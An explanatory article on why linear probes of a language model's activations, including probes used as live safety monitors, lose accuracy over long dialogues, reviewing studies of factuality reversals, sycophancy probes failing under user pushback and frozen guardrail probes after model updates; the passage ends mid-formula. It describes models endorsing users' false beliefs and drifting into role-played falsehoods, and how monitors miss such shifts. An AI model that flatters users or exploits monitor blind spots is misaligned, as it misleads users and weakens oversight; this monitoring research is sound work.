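# Why a Probe Score Falls Over a Long Dialogue: Changed Representation, Invalid Readout or Changed Behaviour

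## Probe scores in a long dialogue and three explanations for a fall

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Researchers use probes to study what models encode, and developers have begun to use them to monitor live conversations. They usually fit a probe on short texts, either a single statement or a question with its answer. Over a long conversation, the probe's scores tend to change, and some fall so far that its classification reverses.

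Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot "Do you have feelings?" at the start of a conversation. The model answers "No", and a truth probe places "No" on the true side and "Yes" on the false side. At turn 40 (a turn is one user message with the model's reply), after a long exchange about its inner life, the model answers "Yes", and the probe's score for "No" has dropped. The model's internal representation of the answer may have changed. But the score would also drop if the probe had stopped measuring truth in this sort of text, and the model could change its answer without any change in what it encodes about the question. The example does not depend on whether models have feelings, because "No" counts as correct only by the researcher's label, which stays the same from turn 1 to turn 40.

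### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list. Leaving out a normalising step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this as

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

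where *h*ₗ is the list after layer *l*, Attnₗ is what the layer brings in from other tokens through its attention mechanism, and MLPₗ is what a further small network adds by working on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, a vector of numbers that a probe can read.

In a chatbot, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Forty turns of dialogue therefore help shape the activation of the word "No" at turn 40, which will almost always differ from the activation of "No" at turn 1. The activations at turn 1 stay the same because later text cannot affect them. A researcher who compares the two is comparing separate computations on the same words, and it remains an open question whether the later activation encodes something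 different about feelings.

To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, and looks for a direction that separates the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with plain statements about which country a city is in, among others, reading the activation at the closing punctuation mark. Their simplest recipe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones, which gives a vector pointing from false to true. Logistic regression, another common method, adjusts a vector and a constant until the scores predict the labels as well as they can. With either method the score of a new activation *h* is

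*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is the direction and *b* the offset (zero in some probes). A positive score puts the item on the true side, a negative one on the false side. Movement at right angles to *w* leaves the score alone, however large it is.

Researchers often summarize probe scores with the margin or the AUROC. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the incorrect one. Suppose the correct answer is "No". If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 at turn 1, the margin is 5. If "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 1 at turn 40, the margin is −2. The AUROC covers a whole set of questions and is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means guessing. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the AUROC, so it can stay at 1 even after a downward shift has moved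 every score below zero, where the probe classifies even correct answers as false.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the order has reversed, though this is easily mistaken for lost information. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that flipping the sign of a score turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. A probe at 0.1 therefore sorts the answers as well as a probe at 0.9, but the property that the 0.1 probe sorts them by is now in doubt.

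### Following the score through a conversation

A researcher who tracks a score must choose where in each turn to read it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, added a yes/no question to the conversation at a given turn, supplied an answer themselves, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". This gives a score for each answer, including the one the model would not have chosen. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, fitted probes for states such as wellbeing and interest and averaged the score over every token of the model's own reply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a similar average, projected onto a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. This projection fell in therapy-like and philosophical conversations and stayed fairly steady in coding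 ones.

When the probe score is averaged over the reply, a change in what the model writes directly affects the score. A test question avoids that but disturbs what is being measured. When Martorell and Bianchi added a question asking the model to rate its own state, the probe score at the start of the answer differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the same position after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the score just as much. Asking the same question at turn 1 and turn 40 partly removes this problem, unless the disturbance grows with the conversation.

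In replay, a researcher feeds a model a finished script of a conversation it need not have taken part in, presenting the assistant's lines as the model's own earlier replies. Activations depend on the tokens, not on who wrote them, so they are the same over a replayed line as they would be if the model had written it. Replay lets a researcher test several models on the same forty turns, or change one turn and keep the others fixed. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a published conversation about a model's consciousness to Google's Gemma 3, then held a live version of the conversation. In both, the factuality scores reversed for questions on that topic.

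### Three explanations and their predictions

A researcher needs two probes to tell the explanations apart. The fixed probe is the one from turn 1, applied unchanged at turn 40. The refitted probe is trained on new labelled activations from late in the conversation. These should come from statements the conversation has not addressed, such as ones about capital cities, placed after the same forty turns. The feelings question should be kept out of the training data and used as the test. If the researcher trained the new probe on questions about feelings and kept "No" as the correct label, the probe could learn to classify as correct whatever the model now represents as false. It would then appear to succeed whichever explanation was right.

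Representational change is a change in what the activations encode about an item. In the example, the model at turn 40 encodes "Yes" as the true answer, or no longer marks either answer as true. The fixed probe's score correctly falls, and the refitted probe gives the same result. The model will usually answer "Yes" as well, since later layers compute the answer from these activations, but those layers may use other information instead.

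Readout invalidity means that the probe's direction or offset fails to measure the intended concept in a new context. Under this explanation, the activations at turn 40 still encode "No" as true, but they have shifted so that the old *w* and *b* no longer detect this. The fixed probe's score falls, but a refitted probe classifies "No" as true again, and the model still answers "No".

Behavioural change is a change in the output, whatever happened to the activations. In the pure case, the model answers "Yes", perhaps because the conversation has given it a role in which "Yes" is the expected answer, while its activations still mark "No" as true. If the researcher supplies the answers, neither probe's score should fall. Behavioural change can lower a score mostly when the score is averaged over the model's own reply, because the probe is then scoring different words: "Yes, I feel things" instead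 of "No, I don't". A score would also fall with the answer if the probe had learned to detect the answer expected in the situation, because that answer was also the true one in every training example.

| If only this happened | Fixed probe at turn 40 | Refitted probe at turn 40 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational change | "No" has fallen | "No" is still low | Usually "Yes" |
| Readout invalidity | "No" has fallen | "No" is back on the true side | "No" |
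| Behavioural change | "No" holds, if the researcher supplies the answers | "No" is on the true side | "Yes" |

A real conversation can combine these explanations in any mixture. In the example, an invalid readout may well explain the entire fall in the score, but it cannot explain why the model answers "Yes". Forty turns might also shift every activation enough to make the probe's offset wrong and, separately, reverse what the model encodes about feelings. Part of the fall would then be an artefact and part would be real, and refitting the probe would remove only the artefact.

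The model's output also can't replace the probe score. Martorell and Bianchi found that between turn 1 and turn 10, probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations on average, while the models' ratings of the same states rose. Refitting the probe may not show what caused a fall either. Jayabahu notes that when a researcher fits a new probe for each condition, a difference in the results can come from the representation or from the new probe.

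Each explanation calls for a different response from someone who runs a probe as a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed monitors that now run on its public Gemini models. The system can intervene when the score passes a threshold. The team trained the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones took more than ten times the resources, and found that existing probe designs performed poorly on long inputs. In a long dialogue, a monitor of this kind applies a fixed probe to inputs very different from those it was trained on.

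In the feelings conversation, if the representation had changed, the alarm would be correct and the model would need attention. If the readout had become invalid, the probe would need refitting or a new threshold, and until then the operator could trust neither its alarms nor their absence. If only the behaviour had changed, a probe applied to supplied answers would raise no alarm, and the operator would have to catch the change in the output.

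### What a changed internal state can mean

Even after ruling out a faulty probe, a researcher who says that the model's internal state changed could mean three things. The early verdict on the feelings question may be gone by turn 40, because the conversation has erased it or replaced it with the opposite one. It may be present in another form, along a direction that the fixed probe does not read. Or it may still be present and readable as before, but no longer affect the answer.

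Absence is the hardest of these to establish. A refitted probe that does no better than guessing suggests that the information is absent, but Barez and colleagues caution that the probe may instead be too simple to extract it. Trying other kinds of probe can show that the information is present if one succeeds, but even if they all fail, an untried kind might still work.

If a refitted probe succeeds where the fixed one fails, the form of the representation has changed. The definitions above class this as readout invalidity because the activations still encode the same thing about the item, although many people would naturally call it a changed representation. Much disagreement over falling scores may be about this choice of words. Neuroscientists call a similar problem representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes how decoders fitted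 to neural recordings from one day do progressively worse on more distant days.

There is good evidence that models can carry information and fail to use it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models dialogues in which a user revises a preference several times and then asks for the current one. When the models returned an outdated preference, a linear probe over 21 candidates still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in a Qwen model and 82.2% in a Llama model. With shuffled labels, the average was between 3.2% and 6.4%. Similarly, a model at turn 40 could carry "No" but say "Yes".

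A probe only reads activations, so it can't show on its own whether the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. Steering does this by adding a vector to the activations, often the probe's own direction multiplied by some strength. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model moved towards labelling them true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled them true as confidently as it did true statements, their best direction reached 0.85. This is strong evidence that the model used the direction in those short prompts, but little evidence about turn 40 of a conversation.

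Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on one text and saves chosen activations, then runs it on a second text, overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones, and checks how the output changes. Suppose the model answers "No" to "Do you have feelings?" at turn 1 but answers differently at turn 40. The researcher could save the activations over the question at turn 1 and paste them over the same words at turn 40. If the answer goes back to "No", those activations are enough to restore it. Pasting from turn 40 into turn 1 tests whether the original activations were necessary for the "No". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other, since a model may have a second route to the same answer.

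## Four changes that lower the same score

With a single test question, a researcher can tell little more than that the score for "No" has fallen. With a few hundred questions whose answers are known, the researcher can also check how the scores for correct and incorrect answers have moved relative to each other, which narrows down the possible causes considerably. The scores can move in four basic ways, and a real conversation can combine them.

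### Midpoint and margin

Call the correct answers the positive class and the incorrect ones the negative class, and write μ⁺ and μ⁻ for their average activations at a given turn. Because the score is linear, the average score of a class equals the score of its average activation. Subtracting one class's average score from the other's gives the margin:

*w* · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) = ‖*w*‖ ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ cos θ

The double bars stand for length, and θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the line from the negative mean to the positive mean. The offset *b* cancels out. With a fixed probe, *w* doesn't change, so the margin can fall only if the two means move closer together or the line between them turns away from *w*.

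Averaging the two scores instead gives the midpoint:

*w* · (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 + *b*

The midpoint is halfway between the two classes' average scores on the probe's scale, where the threshold is 0. The positive class's average score is the midpoint plus half the margin, so a drop in either can lower it.

AUROC, which compares one positive score with one negative score at a time, depends on the margin but not on the midpoint. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

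AUROC = Φ(margin / √2σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the difference between two scores varies more than either score alone.

Accuracy depends on both the margin and the midpoint. When the classes are equally large, it is the average of Φ((margin/2 + midpoint)/σ), the share of positive items above zero, and Φ((margin/2 − midpoint)/σ), the share of negative items below zero. Moving the midpoint away from zero raises accuracy on one class but lowers it more on the other.

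The margin means little without the spread, σ. If every activation shrank to a sixth of its length, a margin of 6 would become 1, but σ would shrink by the same factor. With an offset of zero, accuracy and AUROC would not change.

### A worked example

In this example, activations have only two coordinates. At turn 1 the class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe has *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0, so its score is the first coordinate. The margin is 6 and accuracy is 99.9%. Each of the following changes lowers the positive class's average score from 3 to about 0.5.

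In a shift, every point moves by −2.5 along the first coordinate, which puts the means at (0.5, 0) and (−5.5, 0). The classes are as far apart as before, but 31% of the positive items now fall below the threshold. Changing the offset to 2.5 repairs the probe completely.

A rotation by 80° moves the means to (0.52, 2.95) and (−0.52, −2.95). They are still 6 apart, but almost all of the separation now lies along the second coordinate, which the probe does not use. The margin is 6 × cos 80°, or 1.04. A new probe with direction (0.17, 0.98) separates the classes as well as the old one did at turn 1.

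Shrinkage moves the class means to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) but leaves the spread within each class at 1. The classes now overlap heavily, and no other direction separates them better than the probe's current one.

In a crossing, 5 of every 12 positive items move near (−3, 0), where the negative items are, and the other 7 stay. The average score is again 0.5, although hardly any items score near 0.5. The positive items that stayed score higher than a negative item almost every time, and those that crossed do so half the time, so the AUROC is 7/12 + 5/12 × 1/2, or 0.79.

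| Change | Margin | Midpoint | Accuracy, fixed probe | AUROC, fixed probe | Accuracy, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (turn 1) | 6 | 0 | 99.9% | above 0.999 | 99.9% |
| Shift by −2.5 | 6 | −2.5 | 84.6% | above 0.999 | 99.9% |
| Rotation by 80° | 1.04 | 0 | 69.9% | 0.77 | 99.9% |
| Shrinkage | 1 | 0 | 69.1% | 0.76 | 69.1% |
| Crossing of 5 in 12 | 3.5 | −1.25 | 79.1% | 0.79 | 79.1% |

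The AUROC identifies the shift, but it cannot separate rotation from shrinkage. These look nearly identical on the fixed probe, so the researcher has to refit the probe to tell them apart. Refitting doesn't correct shrinkage or crossing, but a histogram of the scores distinguishes the two. The positive items form one hump near 0.5 under shrinkage and two humps, at 3 and −3, under crossing.

Shift and rotation make the readout invalid, since the activations still separate the classes. Crossing is a change in how the model represents particular items, provided the probe was measuring truth to begin with. Shrinkage is also a change in representation, unless the separation has moved somewhere a linear probe cannot detect it. A purely behavioural change moves none of these points as long as the researcher supplies the answers.

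Two cases remain indistinguishable even with all of these numbers. If the classes rotate by 180°, the positive and negative items swap places. The same happens if every item in both classes crosses to the other side. In both cases, a refitted probe would separate the classes perfectly, with its direction reversed. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs statements that the conversation gave the model no reason to re-evaluate. If those have also changed sides, the whole axis has probably turned.

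Angles also become hard to interpret in high dimensions. Suppose the classes are 6 apart, as before, but have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, and the researcher estimates each mean from 100 items. The sampling error in the estimated difference then has a length of about 9, more than the difference itself. Two estimates from separate samples of the same classes would be about 72° apart, even with no rotation. Real activations usually concentrate their spread in fewer directions, which reduces the problem. Still, the angle between an early and a late direction is hard to judge without the angle between directions estimated from two halves of the early data.

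### Frozen probes with a misplaced threshold

An almost pure shift can occur when developers update a model and keep the old probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that flag unsafe text, with thresholds set to raise false alarms on a chosen share of harmless inputs. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, one such probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. If the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve, a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations in those scores would produce this increase in false alarms. The scores rose in this case and no dialogue was involved, but the same algebra applies to a fall over a long dialogue.

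Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied a case closer to a long dialogue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* Their subject was factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief. In one side experiment, they fitted a linear probe to distinguish sycophantic responses from others, using single messages in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example "I believe the answer is" followed by one of the options. They then froze the probe and applied it to other forms of pressure, using candidate responses they supplied. The results are averages over an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

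On new questions with the same wording, the probe was right 99.4% of the time, with an AUROC of 1.000. Close paraphrases and a set of questions from a different source made no difference. But when the user pushed back after the model had answered, accuracy fell to 50.8% on one set of questions and 50.3% on the other, which is chance. The AUROCs were still 0.786 and 0.820. Results were much the same when users argued for the wrong answer, with accuracies of about 52% and AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.800.

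Under pushback, the midpoint moved a long way and the margin lost around three quarters of its size. Shapira and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that the probe still ranks responses correctly and that only the threshold fails. A shift alone would have left the AUROC at 1.000, but it fell to 0.786 and 0.820, which means that the probe puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. Under the bell-curve formula, these values correspond to margins of 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations, while an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 requires a margin of at least 4.7. Even with the best possible threshold, accuracy under pushback would reach only about 71% to 74%. Rotation, shrinkage or crossing could have reduced the margin, but the cause cannot be determined from the published figures because the experiment did not include a refitted probe.

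The probe worked only in conditions with a single message, and the conditions in which it failed all placed the pressure in a second user turn, after an answer from the model. Either the new kind of pressure or the extra turn may have caused the failure, and the difference matters for long dialogues. Testing a new kind of pressure within a single message would separate the two explanations. The researchers wrote such prompts, in which the user simply wants a particular answer to be right, but they report no probe results for them.

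### Measured rotations

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured angles and lengths directly. They gave four models a statement, such as one about which country a stretch of water belongs to, and instructed each model to support or refute it. They did this both with the statement alone and with a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement, they subtracted the activation in the false case from the activation in the true case to get a truth vector. The angle between the vectors with and without the passage measures rotation, and the ratio of their lengths shows whether the separation has grown or shrunk.

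In all four models, the angle between the two vectors was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, shrank in the middle layers, and then either stayed the same or grew again. It never reached zero. The length ratios in the table cover eight sets of statements. The last column gives the final-layer angle with a passage that contradicts what the model has learned, minus the angle with one of five kinds of random text.

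| Model | Angle starts to fall | Angle is smallest | Length ratio peaks | Length ratio, final layer | Extra angle from contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | around layer 9 | near layer 15 | layers 15–20 | 1.01 to 1.34 | 13.0° to 22.4° |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | around layer 9 | near layer 15 | layers 10–15 | 0.85 to 1.18 | 12.5° to 16.7° |
| Qwen3 4B | layers 14–16 | layers 20–25 | around layer 22 | 0.98 to 1.13 | −0.8° to 8.5° |
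| SmolLM3 3B | layers 14–16 | layers 20–25 | layers 17–19 | 0.95 to 1.26 | 2.0° to 4.9° |

The middle layers look safest for reusing a probe fitted without context. A longer truth vector helps only a little, because the margin is the product of length and cosine. If the vector grows by a third but turns by 60°, the margin still falls to two thirds of its original value. Adding a passage doesn't usually seem to shrink the vector. Most of the final-layer length ratios are at or above 1, though Mistral's fell to 0.85 and 0.87 on political and scientific fact-checks. The ratio also leaves out the spread within each class, so true and false statements may not be easier to separate even when it is above 1.

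These measurements cannot detect a shift, because subtracting the false activation from the true one removes any movement that a passage causes in both. They also mix rotation with crossing, because Adarsh and colleagues computed an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles. If a contradicting passage leads the model to treat a true statement as false, the truth vector for that statement roughly reverses. If the usual angle is 60° and a third of the vectors reverse, to 120°, the average rises by 20°. That is about the size of the effect in Llama, so the extra angle may come from crossing in some statements rather than from rotation in all of them.

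The right angles in the early layers are open to a similar doubt, because the angles would also average 90° if half the vectors pointed the same way and half pointed the opposite way. The researchers shuffled the order of the "Yes" and "No" options, and early layers may encode little more than the letter of the chosen option. If the order differed between the prompts with and without a passage, that alone would often have reversed the vectors. The error bars on the angle were wider in early layers, but this is only weak evidence for such a mixture.

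It is unclear how much the angle affects a model's answers. The angle correlated only weakly with changes in the models' probabilities for "True" and "False". The length ratio correlated more strongly in some middle layers, at 0.6 to 0.8, but not consistently. In a later version of the paper, Adarsh and colleagues add that steering along the truth vectors reliably flips the output, so the vectors affect behaviour. The average passage length ranged from 51 to 658 words across the sets, and none of the passages was a conversation.

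*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger rotation between models told to be honest and models told to lie. In a Llama model, the directions from false to true statements were roughly parallel under the two instructions in the early layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9, became perpendicular, and were almost opposite by the later layers. The same happened when the model was told to agree with a user's wrong opinion. This rotation occurs across layers within one pass through the model, not across turns, but it means that a probe fitted on honest answers at a late layer would give reversed scores under an instruction to lie.

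The perpendicular stage helps distinguish a half-turn from a complete crossing. If statements had crossed one at a time, the classes would have been thoroughly mixed when half of them had crossed, and no linear classifier could have separated them. But Yang and colleagues found that classifiers fitted within each condition separated true from false with high accuracy in the early and middle layers, where the turn begins. This favours a rotation of the whole axis. After the turn, the axis might still represent either the truth of the statement or the answer the model is about to give.

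### True change, a recalibrated scale and a redefined concept

Questionnaire researchers met a similar problem when interpreting changes in ratings. For example, staff might rate their managers higher after the managers have been trained. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reproduces their definitions. Alpha change is a real change in the level of something, on a constant scale and with a constant meaning. In beta change, the respondents have recalibrated the scale. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives the example of a person who rates a behaviour 2 and later rates the identical behaviour 3. In gamma change, the respondents have redefined the concept, so that "peer leadership"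 means something different to them after the training.

Crossing resembles alpha change, and a shift resembles beta change. Rotation can look like gamma change. Shrinkage could be alpha or beta change, depending on whether the spread within each class has shrunk along with the distance between the classes.

Bedeian and colleagues also proposed a correction. Both times, respondents rate an ideal situation as well as the actual one. By definition, the ideal ratings cannot show alpha change, so any movement in them must come from the scale or the concept. The researcher fits a line, later ideal = *a* + *b* × earlier ideal (here *b* is a slope, not a probe's offset). If *b* is 1 and *a* is not 0, respondents have shifted the whole scale by a constant. If *b* differs from 1, they have changed its intervals. The researcher then uses the line to convert the old ratings to the new scale and, once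 gamma change is ruled out, treats any remaining difference as real.

Something similar could work for a probe, using statements that the conversation has not touched in place of the ideal ratings. If those statements behaved like the classes in the worked example, a line through the two class averages would have *a* = −2.5 and *b* = 1 after the shift, which is the right correction. After either rotation or shrinkage, *a* would be 0 and *b* about 0.17. Rescaling the scores would bring the margin back to 6, but it would stretch the spread by the same factor and so recover no accuracy. The statements also need a check that ideal ratings do not, because forty turns about a model's inner life could still change its representation of capital cities.

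The comparison is imperfect because a respondent is both the judge and the measuring instrument, and can recalibrate, while a fixed probe can't. The probe's *w* and *b* are the same at turn 40 as at turn 1, and only the activations have changed.

The comparison is less accurate still for gamma change, because rotation and redefinition can each happen without the other. A model can encode truth along a new axis while sorting every statement exactly as before. It can also keep the old axis but, by turn 40, treat "true" as "true in the story we are telling". Statements that hold only in the story will then cross to the positive side, which is the same pattern that resembled alpha change. We therefore cannot tell from class means and angles whether the model has changed its verdict about feelings or is now applying a different standard of truth.

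The psychometric labels also lacked a reliable test. Golembiewski and Billingsley acknowledged in 1980 that they could not specify what counted as beta change under their own procedure. Schmitt and colleagues later compared three techniques on 110 students who rated an instructor early in a course and again just before or just after the first exam. Two techniques led to fairly similar conclusions, and the third led to rather different ones. Students who have sat an exam cannot repeat their rating as if they had not, but researchers studying a language model can replay the same forty turns as often as needed with a different question at the end, which gives them a clear advantage.

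## The factuality direction that reversed during conversations

A researcher can check whether a probe still works late in a conversation by testing it there on unrelated questions. Lampinen and colleagues did this in January 2026 with a factuality probe in long dialogues with Google's Gemma 3. The probe still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones on unrelated questions, but it came to rank the incorrect answers higher on questions about the subject of the dialogue.

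### A probe trained on opposite day

Most of the experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Lampinen and colleagues prepared sets of yes/no questions, with "Yes" the correct answer to half of each set. They supplied both answers to every question, so each question gave one activation labelled factual and one labelled non-factual. They then fitted a logistic regression to these activations, with a penalty on large weights to discourage the probe from relying on quirks of the training questions.

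They summarized the scores with a margin, taken one question at a time and averaged over the *n* questions in a set:

margin = (1/*n*) Σ [*s*(correct answer) − *s*(incorrect answer)]

The offset cancels, as before. The balance between "Yes" and "No" questions also cancels any general shift toward one answer. If a conversation raises the score of "Yes" by *c* on every question, the difference rises by *c* where "Yes" is correct and falls by *c* where "No" is correct, so the average doesn't change. In an unbalanced set, the same shift would look like a change in factuality.

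A short prompt was enough to reverse the scores of a factuality probe fitted only on questions with nothing before them (an empty context). In the prompt, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted assistant denies that it is opposite day, as the game requires, then says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The factuality scores reversed within a few turns, as did those of a similar probe for ethics. By then Gemma was also giving opposite answers, and its accuracy on generic factual questions was 11.8%, compared with 99.0% in an empty context.

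In an empty context, the true answer is nearly always the answer the model is expected to give, so the probe may have learned either property. Jayabahu later made the same point about probes fitted only where a model is supposed to answer truthfully. To separate the two properties, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training set while keeping the labels tied to the facts. For example, "No" is still the factual answer to whether the Earth is larger than the sun, although the game calls for "Yes". A direction that tracked the expected answer would get these examples wrong.

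Both answers appear in both contexts, so the probe can't predict the label from the context either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that in the training data of several earlier probes, the system prompt alone was enough to predict the label.

Lampinen and colleagues say the new direction separates factuality from more superficial response patterns. If they are right, the facts remained readable on opposite day, and the first probe reversed because its readout was invalid, which better training data fixed. A later reversal is then harder to take at face value, since more varied training data might fix that one too.

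### Two long conversations

One of the long scripts came from a real conversation that Shanahan held with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, which Shanahan and Singler (2024) analysed in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*. It ran to 49 turns and about 43,000 words. Shanahan began by whispering, in asterisks, that no one would see Claude's whispered reply, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote about an AI called Charlie who sometimes drops its mask with humans it trusts. Shanahan then asked about Claude's own consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues changed Claude's name to Gemma and replayed the script. For a second script, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 write a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some Indian spiritual traditions, in which the assistant reinforces misleading ideas.

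In both conversations, the margin on generic questions roughly held. The margin on questions about the topic was positive in an empty context and negative by the end. The model's own answers moved in the same direction:

| Question set | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
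| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The evidence of a reversal is stronger for chakras than for consciousness. A model that answered "Yes" to everything would score 50% on a balanced set, so 0% on chakras means that Gemma gave the wrong answer to both the "Yes" questions and the "No" questions. Its answers on consciousness certainly got worse, but it is less certain that they reversed. All three percentages in that row are multiples of 1/22, so the set may contain as few as 22 questions, with 8 correct answers after the conversation. Random guessing would get 8 or fewer right about one time in seven.

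The identity questions, about what kind of system the model is, make it harder to say which questions are unrelated to a conversation. Accuracy on them barely changed after the conversation about consciousness but fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the one about chakras, so a conversation can evidently affect answers to questions beyond its subject. Generic facts are a good check on the probe because they are far from the subjects of both scripts, but for the same reason they provide little information about how the probe performs on questions closer to those subjects.

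When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two answers separately, they found that the consciousness conversation had also shifted scores in general towards the non-factual side. Both this shift and the reversal would disrupt a monitor with a fixed threshold.

Factuality became reliably decodable at around layers 24 to 26, and the results were fairly stable from there on, particularly for chakras. A probe trained without the opposite-day examples showed similar reversals in these conversations, so including those examples made little difference. The answer expected of the model may never have been the source of the problem. Alternatively, opposite day, an announced game with a simple rule, may be poor preparation for a long conversation with no announced rule.

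### Changing the script

The scores probably didn't reverse because another company's model wrote the consciousness script. Text that Gemma would never have produced might disturb its activations, but the scores also reversed in the live conversation described earlier. Lampinen and colleagues also take the agreement between live and replayed conversations as a sign of role play, because the change occurs whether the model is generating the conversation or passively mimicking it. This is weak evidence, since identical tokens give identical activations whoever wrote them. A live conversation differs from a replay only in containing text to which Gemma assigns high probability.

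In another script, two language models argue opposite sides of whether they are conscious, and Gemma plays them in alternating turns. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth with the side it was playing. The context only gets longer, so a gradual effect of length cannot produce these swings. The original verdict cannot have been permanently lost either, because the scores recovered a turn later. The swings also count against any slow deterioration of the probe, since neighbouring turns share nearly all of their preceding text. We would expect such swings if the probe reads the answer the current speaker would give.

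Stories had a much smaller effect. In these tests, the user asked for a story, the assistant supplied one, and the factual questions came afterwards. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun left the scores almost unchanged. A story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations. Describing a false idea at length is therefore not enough to reverse the scores.

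Lampinen and colleagues conclude that models adapt more when a conversation has cast them in a role than when the pretence is explicit, as in a story. But the stories also differ from the conversations in other ways. In the stories, the assistant never asserts the false claims in its own voice, or repeats them over many turns to a user who takes them seriously. A model that treated earlier text as evidence about the world should also discount a story but not a sincere conversation, so changed beliefs would explain the contrast about as well as role play does.

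The last variation adds one exchange to the end of the chakras script. The user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the assistant then criticizes those replies. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct side but stayed below zero. The margin on generic questions fell, which Lampinen and colleagues had not expected, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, compared with 95.0% before the exchange.

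Here the generic margin does not match the model's answers. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticizing itself may have made the model less confident in what followed, but they leave this idea for later work. A partial rotation or a general shrinkage would also lower the generic margin. Shrinkage would bring a negative margin closer to zero too, so some of the apparent recovery on chakras might have come from a weaker readout. Comparing each margin with the spread of the scores around it would help settle this.

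### Smaller models and another family

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), all three sizes accept up to 128,000 tokens and share one general design, so the small model had not exceeded its context limit. If long text made factuality probes fail in general, the probe should have failed on the 4-billion-parameter model too. Lampinen and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of size from that of the small model's weaker grasp of context. A model that makes little use of a conversation is unlikely to change its representations much in response to it.

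The factuality and ethics scores of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day. But the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, which is no better than guessing, so there was no baseline for measuring a change on them. The abstract describes the changes as occurring across model families, which is true for opposite day, but the evidence from long conversations comes only from Gemma.

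### A probe found without labels

A reversal might also be a peculiarity of probes trained on labels. To check, Lampinen and colleagues turned to contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed to find truth in activations without being given any correct answers. The method completes each question with "Yes" and with "No", and subtracts the average activation of each group so that the words themselves no longer give the answers away. It then looks for a direction that turns the two activations into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and minimizes

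(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

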